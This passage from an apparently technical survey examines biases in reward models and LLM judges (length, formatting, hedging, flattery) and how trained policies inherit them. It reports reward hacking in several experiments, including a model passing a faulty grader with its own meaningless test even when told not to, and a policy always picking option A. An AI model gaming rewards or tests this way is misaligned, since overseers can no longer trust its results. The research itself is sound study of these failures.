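Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each style of the better response with each style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is Easy if the better response has the more elaborate style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the worse response has the more elaborate style.

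Of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy. It was right in 70.1% of all comparisons but only 46.6% of the Hard ones. On Hard comparisons it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Patterning in Practice* reused the test set in September 2026 and reports results by domain. The table shows the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, before the researchers tried to correct its biases. The last column is calculated from the others.

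| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Scorer slope for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | +61 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | +44 |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | +67 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | +2 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | +21 |

The slope equals Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy. In chat, the model chose the more elaborate response in 90.5% of Easy comparisons, where that choice was right, and in 70.1% of Hard comparisons, where it was wrong. These rates average 80.3% and give a slope of +61 points.

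Pooling the domains hides most of this variation. Overall accuracy on Hard comparisons was 42.4%, slightly worse than guessing. That average combines a very high score on harmful requests with a mathematics score so low that reversing the model's verdicts would improve it.

One reason the slopes for different domains are not directly comparable is that the length gap between the styles varies by domain. The better chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one, whereas the better code responses average 503 and 628. The chat slope therefore measures the effect of making a response nearly nine times as long, and the code slope the effect of making it about a quarter longer.

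The other reason is that a slope depends on how easily the model can tell the two responses apart by their content. In code, Normal accuracy is 52.2%, so the model barely distinguishes right programs from wrong ones, and even a small bonus for style can decide the ranking. On harmful requests, Normal accuracy is 98.6%. The model may well reward style there too, but too little to change the ranking.

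Comparing versions of the same response would remove the second problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly named entanglement instead of superposition, a difference of 0.01. Adding a closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

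RM-Bench already contains three versions of every response, so an auditor could calculate these differences for each domain. But the concise versions are summaries, so some of the difference would come from missing content.

RM-Bench also can't reveal a sign reversal, such as a scorer preferring long answers in a domain where readers prefer short ones. Each right answer and each wrong answer appears in all three styles, so style is unrelated to correctness and should have no effect on the score in any domain. The benchmark can still show that a scorer relies too much on style.

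Liu and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict the quality of policies trained with the reward models. The correlation with performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older test set RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures to check whether a scorer agrees with people. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage of pairs in which the scorer disagrees with the majority of three human annotators. People judged 100 pairs for each of the five features. For length, skew was 60.1% for the reward models (a slope of +20 points) and 33.7% for people (a slope of −33 points).

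Reward models can have high skew and still agree with people. Their skew for list structure was 89.5%, much higher than for length, but they disagreed with people in only about 15% of those pairs, so people must have chosen the structured version in at least about three quarters of them. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

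LLM judges had different faults from the reward models, which were much closer to people on flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

The study doesn't report results by domain, and its results for different features aren't all comparable because it tested them on different sets of questions. It tested length, structure and jargon on 100 general questions from Arena, vagueness on questions about language-processing research, and flattery on questions in which the user expresses an opinion. The high miscalibration for vagueness could therefore come from the feature or from the kind of question. The Arena questions also mix topics, so readers may have wanted longer answers to some and shorter answers to others.

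### Verbose mathematics answers

Trying to remove a scorer's preference for long answers can leave it preferring short ones. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models on GSM8K's school math problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct answer (to 477 words on average). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one.

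| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, couldn't tell right from wrong when the answers were about the same length, but it did well when the right one was longer. The four newer models were more accurate on answers of similar length, but their accuracy fell when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and the researchers think this overcorrected.

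The incorrect answer was the same in both columns, so the change comes from lengthening the correct one. Readers may dislike a school mathematics answer of nearly 500 words, so a small penalty for verbosity could be appropriate, but it should not be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

A test that pooled all the domains would have given the opposite impression of the newer models. On RewardBench 2, which covers several kinds of task, score correlated positively with length for all five reward models (0.27 to 0.61). An auditor who saw only these correlations might add a length penalty, which would worsen the newer models' errors on verbose mathematics answers.

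The two results don't prove that the newer models' slopes reverse between domains. The RewardBench 2 correlations mix answers to different prompts, and the better answers in that test set may be longer. The researchers also measured the correlation between score and length among 64 responses to the same prompt. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 for general requests and 0.08 for school mathematics, but without the signs, these averages don't show which models favoured length in which domain.

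### Hedged answers in four datasets

*One Bias After Another* also tests hedging, using phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". The researchers require a reward model that can do the task to rank four answers in this order, from best to worst:

1. A correct answer stated directly
2. The correct answer with a hedge
3. An incorrect answer with a hedge
4. The incorrect answer stated directly

A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, but it should never put an incorrect answer ahead of a correct one. But hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The LLM judges in EMBER showed a similar penalty.

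The results for incorrect answers differ between datasets. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of an incorrect answer. Under the required order, this should be 100%. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, PlausibleQA contains factual questions with believable wrong answers, and BIG-bench is a mixture of tasks.

| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench |
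|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |

The AllenAI model's slope for hedging incorrect answers is −89 points in school mathematics and +25 on PlausibleQA. With 738 PlausibleQA questions, the interval around 62.6% is about ±3.5 points, so the change of sign is unlikely to be chance. The average over the four datasets is 26%, which would wrongly suggest that the model penalizes hedging everywhere.

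An incorrect answer should score higher when it is hedged in all four datasets, but the AllenAI model's slope has the right sign only on PlausibleQA and the wrong sign on the other three. An auditor therefore can't assume that a scorer whose slope changes between domains has learned the correct exception.

On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model's treatment of hedging also depended on whether it could identify the correct answer. It preferred the direct version of that answer 84.6% of the time when it could, and 23.5% of the time when it couldn't. This pattern is sensible, since hedging is more appropriate when the scorer can't identify the correct answer. In school mathematics, the model preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both cases.

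The required order reflects a choice about which answers should score higher, and that choice may not suit every domain. The order always ranks a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged one. A clinician might prefer the hedged answer if an error would be dangerous, so an auditor testing a medical scorer needs clinicians' verdicts instead of this fixed order.

### LLM judges differ in direction

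*Judging the Judges*, from April 2026, measured five LLM judges' preference for length on 50 pairs of shorter and longer answers. The longer answers mostly added filler, so the right verdict was a tie. The table shows the scorer slope for length with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +46 |
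| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 |

With 50 pairs, the interval around a slope near zero can be as wide as ±28 points. There is therefore strong evidence that Llama favours longer answers and that Claude Sonnet 4 favours them less, but only weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter ones. Either way, a length bias in one judge can't be assumed in another, and a correction designed for Llama could make Claude penalise length.

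Asking GPT-4o to reason first moved its slope by 30 points, so results from one prompt may not hold for the same judge with another. The judge's generation also matters, since the newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* all penalized padding.

As a control to check that the judges weren't ignoring useful content, the study cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version in each pair was more complete. With the plain prompt, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. An auditor should include pairs like these, because a judge that ignored both content and length would also have a slope of zero on the filler pairs.

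The study reports a formatting slope for each topic, which few other studies do. The table shows the preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +100 | +100 | +35 | +25 | +95 |
| Coding | +85 | +90 | −15 | +40 | +85 |
| Factual questions | +90 | +100 | +40 | +70 | +80 |
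| Following instructions | +80 | +50 | +35 | +55 | +60 |
| Creative writing | +25 | 0 | −45 | +10 | +40 |

Every judge had its lowest slope in creative writing, where formatting seems least useful, and GPT-4o's was negative. The judges may therefore have learned that the value of formatting depends on the task. Each slope comes from only ten questions, shown in both orders, so the smaller differences are unreliable and GPT-4o's negative slope could be due to chance.

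The table can't show which of these slopes are wrong. Two people judged 30 of the pairs, but the study reports their preference only for all topics combined, so a slope of +100 in mathematics may be close to what readers want or far too high.

### Few tests measure both slopes in every domain

None of these studies measures both the scorer slope and readers' target slope in each domain. RM-Bench separates its domains but sets the target to zero. *One Bias After Another* reports hedging results separately for four datasets but applies the same required order to all of them, and its experiment with verbose answers covers only mathematics. Bharadwaj and colleagues collect human verdicts but report them by feature. Zhou and colleagues and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* report results by type of bias, although their questions cover many topics.

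The main obstacle is probably the cost of human verdicts. Testing five features in six domains with 200 pairs each takes 6,000 pairs, or 18,000 verdicts if three people judge every pair. Running the scorer on all 6,000 pairs costs much less, so an auditor can do that first. Readers' verdicts are most urgent in the domains where the scorer's slope differs from zero, because it can reward the wrong direction only there.

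## What happens when a model is trained on the scores

When developers train a policy on a scorer's output, the scorer's mistaken preference can become a habit in the text that users read. A bad habit can have different causes, each of which needs a different repair. The scorer may have the wrong slope in the domain where the habit appears, the policy may have picked up the habit in another domain, or an earlier correction to the scorer may have caused it.

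### Three routes to a bad habit

| Route | What goes wrong | How it shows in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | The scorer has the wrong sign in a domain, and the policy follows it | Scores rise in that domain while readers or an answer key rate the responses lower |
| Carry-over | The scorer is right where developers use it, but the policy takes the rewarded habit elsewhere | The feature spreads to kinds of prompt that the scorer never scored |
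| Blanket correction | Developers penalise or remove a feature in every domain | The feature becomes rarer everywhere, and quality falls where it was useful |

Suppose a model gives long answers to questions about dates. If its training included such questions and the scorer gives the longer of two versions a higher score, the model probably learned the habit from the scorer's error. If the training prompts were all requests for plans, the scorer never scored an answer about a date, so the model must have carried the habit over from plans. Correcting how the scorer treats length in answers about dates would then change nothing unless developers also added questions about dates to the training.

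Applying the same correction in every domain causes the opposite fault, such as plans with missing steps. This fault is easiest to detect by comparing the policy with one trained the same way but without the correction. Over-optimisation, as in the collapse under internal-confidence rewards, is a separate problem because the feature tracks quality until training pushes it too far.

### Following the scorer in the wrong direction

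The formula for the optimal policy shows how a small scoring error can make a behavior common. Suppose a policy answers the question about the turkey's temperature with the number alone 90% of the time and adds the paragraph on thawing 10% of the time. The scorer gives 0.8 extra points for the paragraph. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^1.6, or about 5, so it appears 35% of the time. If β is 0.2, the multiplier is about 55 and the longer answer appears 86% of the time. The scoring error is the same in both cases, so the scorer's slope alone doesn't predict how common the longer answer will become.

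Several groups have seen policies develop habits like this in fiction:

- *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained for creative writing. The one trained on an ordinary reward model wrote responses that were 45% longer on average and had about seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. The two versions also differed in their training algorithm.
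- *POLARIS* (2026) trained story writers on an LLM judge's ratings. Models that pursued the rubric's positive qualities produced "systematically purple prose", so the developers added a penalty for overwrought language.
- In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the earliest fault to get its own penalty in story training was dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts or merely repeats itself.

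LLM judges may well reward this kind of writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by the researcher Christoph Heilig, who gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. But the experiment involved no training. The four sources show that story writers exploit their scorers, but none compares fiction with a domain where the same feature is a good sign, so they don't show that the scorers learned this preference from another kind of task.

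A test of best-of-N selection links a scorer's slope to wrong answers more clearly. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 807 school mathematics problems. For each problem, each of five reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured longer answers to the same problem, with a correlation of 0.30 between score and length. The researchers then edited DeBERTa's internal state to remove the direction that separates long answers from short ones. The correlation fell to about zero, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, which is about 29 more problems solved.

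The four newer reward models had almost no length preference on these problems, and the same edit changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This suggests that DeBERTa's preference for length caused some of its errors, although the edit may have removed more than that preference. The edit also improved DeBERTa's choices on general requests, at least by a measure that discounts length, so these results don't show a reversal.

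In the closest test of training across domains, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found little harm. For *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checks final answers or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a general reward model. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and programming, the win rate on open-ended requests against an older GPT-4, and the median length of answers to a second set of open-ended requests.

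| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended win rate | Open-ended length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 668 |
| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 434–440 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% | 400 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 729 |

Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, yet training on them improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on correct answers did. The policy trained on chat wrote the longest open-ended answers of the four, but the extra length did not carry over to mathematics. On MATH500, the median length stayed between 433 and 557 tokens after every kind of training, close to the original 466.

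One likely reason training did no harm is that this reward model barely favors longer answers in mathematics. Lamparth and colleagues found that its scores correlated with length at 0.13 among answers to the same general request, but at only 0.02 for school mathematics. The result therefore doesn't rule out harm from a scorer with a stronger length bias.

Policies trained with the reward model also did slightly worse at code. On MBPP, a second programming test, those trained on mathematics or chat prompts scored 56% to 58%, compared with 61% for the policy trained on mathematics with the answer checker. Yin and colleagues did not trace the gap to any particular feature.

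### Creature metaphors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality affected the company's models more widely. Users could choose this personality, called Nerdy, and its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. A separate reward encouraged that style during reinforcement learning.

After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced much of it to the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

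To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the responses with those words higher. This figure counts datasets, not responses, so it shows which responses the reward favored but not by how much.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. To use invented numbers, if the share of responses with a goblin tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Creature words stayed much rarer without the prompt, but there were so many of these responses that they contained a third of all "goblin" mentions.

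The Nerdy reward never scored ordinary responses, so it can't have favoured goblins in them. The policy generalised its use of goblins to those responses. Changing the reward to ignore creature words in ordinary responses would have made no difference to training.

The reward may not have been right even for Nerdy. A creature metaphor can make an answer more playful, as the personality was meant to be, but OpenAI had not intended to reward such metaphors so highly. To settle the question, people would have to compare Nerdy answers with and without these metaphors.

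The habit could also spread without a scorer, because the model's responses were reused as training data and a later model can learn a habit by imitation. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were relevant. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

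OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had already started, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

The parallel growth during training is good evidence of carry-over, but it is observational. OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else may have favoured creature words both with and without the prompt. How much reused responses contributed is also unknown.

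### Controlled tests of carry-over

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small models. They trained a model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how often it did so under others. They repeated this for each combination of 15 prompts, four habits and two models, which gave 120 trained models.

How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When a model learned it under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to the one it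 has without a system prompt.

Playful Mentor sounds much like Nerdy, so one might have expected OpenAI's goblins to stay within Nerdy responses. They largely did, since Nerdy responses still used the word far more often than others. Earlier training may also explain some of the spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught it a second habit, sycophancy, under other prompts. Sycophancy spread more widely after the goblin training, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, which could have a similar effect.

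These models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward. But the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a faulty grader that let the model pass by supplying its own meaningless test. The model exploited the fault in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited doing so. Because the grader was wrong from the start, the experiment shows that a rewarded habit can spread between prompts, but not that a correct reward can cause a bad habit.

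Developers can limit carry-over without changing the scorer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for changes in how the model responds without a system prompt. Llama's rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tested a reward that was correct on every training example. The examples were school mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions, and the right answer was always option A, so a policy could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

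On new problems with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model was right 67% of the time. In 29% of the biased model's responses, the working contained the right number but the model chose a wrong option. The biased model also chose A 77% of the time on 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, compared with 27% for the model trained on shuffled options.

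Some larger models resisted the shortcut, so carry-over isn't inevitable, but it can be hard to undo. After 200 more training steps on shuffled mathematics problems, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. An auditor who checked only mathematics could miss the remaining habit.

Option A has no fixed relationship to quality outside the training set, so this experiment doesn't involve a sign reversal. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to one. Training on solvable problems correctly rewarded definite answers, but it also made the models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, where refusing was right. Adding unanswerable math problems to the training reduced the effect, presumably because the model then had to distinguish the two cases.

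Carry-over is hard to predict. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased 24 traits one at a time, using prompts, examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of fine-tuning's side effects correlated with the results at about 0.35 at most, while results from repeating the fine-tuning on other models correlated at 0.71. The study measured spread between traits rather than between domains, but its results suggest that auditors should measure carry-over directly.

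### Correcting a feature everywhere

Lamparth and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a correction can damage a policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on UltraFeedback's general prompts, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. Training compared four of the policy's responses to each prompt. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

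The researchers set the penalty strength λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds at each setting, for twelve runs in all. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 8 points.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
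| Accuracy on multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. With the strongest penalty, the policy also stated higher probabilities for its answers and was wrong more often on open factual questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher stated probabilities accounted for the other 4.

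Its stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

The runs with λ = 0 show that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They used the same starting model, reward model, prompts and number of steps, but the resulting policies hardly differed from the untrained one in confidence or accuracy. With λ = 8, the changes are too large to attribute to chance, though the size of the accuracy loss on open questions is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. With λ = 4, the changes are in the same direction but could be noise.

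Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Each answer on that test is also a single letter, so a length penalty has little text to shorten.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which removing one bias shifts training pressure onto another feature. Their explanation is that the policy dropped its hedges, which both the length penalty and the reward model discourage, but they did not test this directly. It also doesn't explain why accuracy fell, since removing a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. The replacement habit may also differ between models. They cite an experiment in which policies trained with a similar length penalty became too ready to refuse requests.

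The experiment shows that a penalty applied to every prompt can harm one kind of task and spare another. It is weaker evidence that length was useful on the open questions, because the researchers measured length only on general prompts, not on the trivia. The policy may have learned a terse, confident style from the general prompts and carried it over to the trivia, in which case both the blanket penalty and the carry-over contributed to the harm.

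Correcting for length can also harm best-of-N selection. In the test with 64 answers per problem, Lamparth and colleagues tried a second method, which estimates how scores vary with length across all the problems and subtracts that trend. For AllenAI's reward model, this lowered the accuracy of the selected answers from 71.5% to 67.9%. Within a problem, the model's scores had almost no correlation with length before the correction (0.03), but the correction raised it to 0.15.

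The trend across problems probably differed from the trend within each problem, as it can for length and correctness. If harder problems had longer answers and lower scores, subtracting the trend across problems would add points to longer answers, so the reward model would favour the longer of two answers to the same problem.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

The evidence is most direct for carry-over, where Mishra and colleagues controlled the reward and the training data. The evidence on blanket corrections is one well-controlled training experiment with one policy and one reward model. The evidence that policies follow a reversed slope is indirect. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a policy on a scorer known to have the wrong sign in one domain, then compares readers' verdicts there with their verdicts in a domain where the sign is right.

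Combining two existing designs could do this. Yin and colleagues show how to vary the training prompts and the reward separately. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to isolate one part of a reward. Two judges with different preferences scored every response. The researchers split one judge's reward into the average of the two scores and half the difference between them, then trained a policy on the average alone. In both settings, the policy changed as much as before but no longer picked up that judge's preference, even though the discarded part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

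For length, the experiment would need a scorer that favours longer answers to both plans and quick facts, and readers who want longer plans but shorter facts. Counterfactual pairs would show how much the scorer pays for length in each domain, so that researchers could subtract that amount. They would then train policies from the same starting model and make these comparisons:

| Route | Training prompts | Rewards to compare | Result that would confirm it |
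|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Quick facts | With and without the bonus for length | With the bonus, answers about facts are longer and readers like them less |
| Carry-over | Plans only | With and without the bonus for length | With the bonus, answers about facts are longer and readers like them less, although the scorer never scored any |
| Blanket correction | Both | Bonus removed everywhere, or removed only for facts | Removing it everywhere makes the plans worse |

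The same readers should judge both domains, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. Researchers should also collect several responses to each prompt to check how similar they are. More than four seeds per setting would probably be needed, because with four, Lamparth and colleagues got an interval 23 percentage points wide for accuracy at the strongest penalty.

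## Correcting a scorer and checking the correction

A developer who finds that a scorer has the wrong slope in one domain can remove the feature's influence from every score or make that influence depend on the prompt. Removing it gives a slope of zero, which is wrong in both domains if the correct sign reverses between them, though less wrong than a slope with the opposite sign. Making it depend on the prompt can give both domains the right slope, but this requires data from each. With either method, a better result on a fixed test set does not prove that the correction worked.

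### What each choice gains and loses

In the earlier invented example, 80% of the scorer's inputs are requests for plans and 20% are quick factual questions. The table shows how often each of three rules picks the better answer using only length.

| Rule | Plans | Quick facts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Ignore length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
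| Prefer longer plans and shorter facts | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ignoring length doubles the accuracy on facts, but overall accuracy falls by 15 points. A developer who looked only at the last column would reject the correction, even though it fixed the scorer on facts.

The best argument for removing a proxy is that it limits the damage when nobody knows whether it should raise or lower the score. A scorer that ignores length loses information, but a policy can't exploit it by writing more. Removal also doesn't require identifying the domain, which a jailbreak may disguise.

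The best argument for making the correction depend on the prompt is that a feature whose meaning reverses between domains is still informative in both. Discarding it therefore causes new errors, as it did when Odin removed length from a reward model.

Making the slope depend on the domain works only if the scorer can tell the domains apart. If it misidentifies the domain of a fraction e of prompts, the last rule in the table is right 0.75 − 0.5e of the time. At e = 0.2 that is 65%, no better than always preferring the longer answer. The developer also has to estimate each domain's slope, which can take hundreds of pairs. A reasonable compromise is to use opposite slopes only where measurements clearly support them, and a slope of zero elsewhere.

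### Projecting a direction out of a reward model

*One Bias After Another* removes a feature from a finished reward model without retraining it. For length, the method works as follows:

1. Collect correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a concise and a verbose version.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the hidden state for each, which is the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score.
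3. Subtract the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
4. When scoring a new response with hidden state h, replace h with h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h is the amount of the feature in the hidden state, and α sets how much of it to remove. If the last layer multiplies the hidden state by fixed weights w, the score changes by −α(w·p)(p·h). The factor w·p is the same for every prompt, so as long as p·h tracks length equally well in each domain, the method shifts the slope by the same amount in every domain and leaves the gap between domains unchanged.

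On the mixed tasks of RewardBench 2, using the direction from mathematics lowered the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork's Llama-based model. The Skywork model had penalised verbose mathematics answers, so removing the penalty also made its scores rise faster with length on other tasks.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after a similar correction for hedging. For best-of-N on general requests, the researchers built a new direction from such requests, because how well a direction works depends on the data used to build it.

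Correcting for hedging had a useful side effect. Before the correction, the models preferred plain answers whether or not they could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, all five preferred plain answers when they could identify the correct answer and hedged answers when they couldn't. A strong general preference for plain answers had apparently hidden this sensible exception, and shifting every slope by the same amount was enough to reveal it.

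The right correction strength varies between models. In another test, the reward models chose between "low", "medium" and "high" as the stated confidence of a correct answer. The researchers measured how closely that choice correlated with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. The table shows the correlation at four correction strengths.

| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
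|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two, so a developer needs labelled examples to choose α.

The method failed on agreement with the user, because agreement is a good sign when the user is right and a bad one when the user is wrong. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the five models preferred agreeing with a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out a single direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm.

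### Training a reward model to ignore or penalise a feature

Counterfactual pairs can correct a scorer as well as test it. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from a reward model's training data in which neither response had the target feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original label. They then trained the reward model further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Arena.

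Across five features, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points respectively. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

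Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so neither preference needed lowering. But in the new pairs, the feature appears only in the rejected response, so the model learns to penalise it wherever it occurs.

If a feature's meaning reverses between domains, a developer could build separate pairs for each domain. For quick facts, the developer would add the paragraph on thawing to the rejected answer. For plans, the preferred answer would include that paragraph and the rejected one would omit it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this version, but it would use the same tools.

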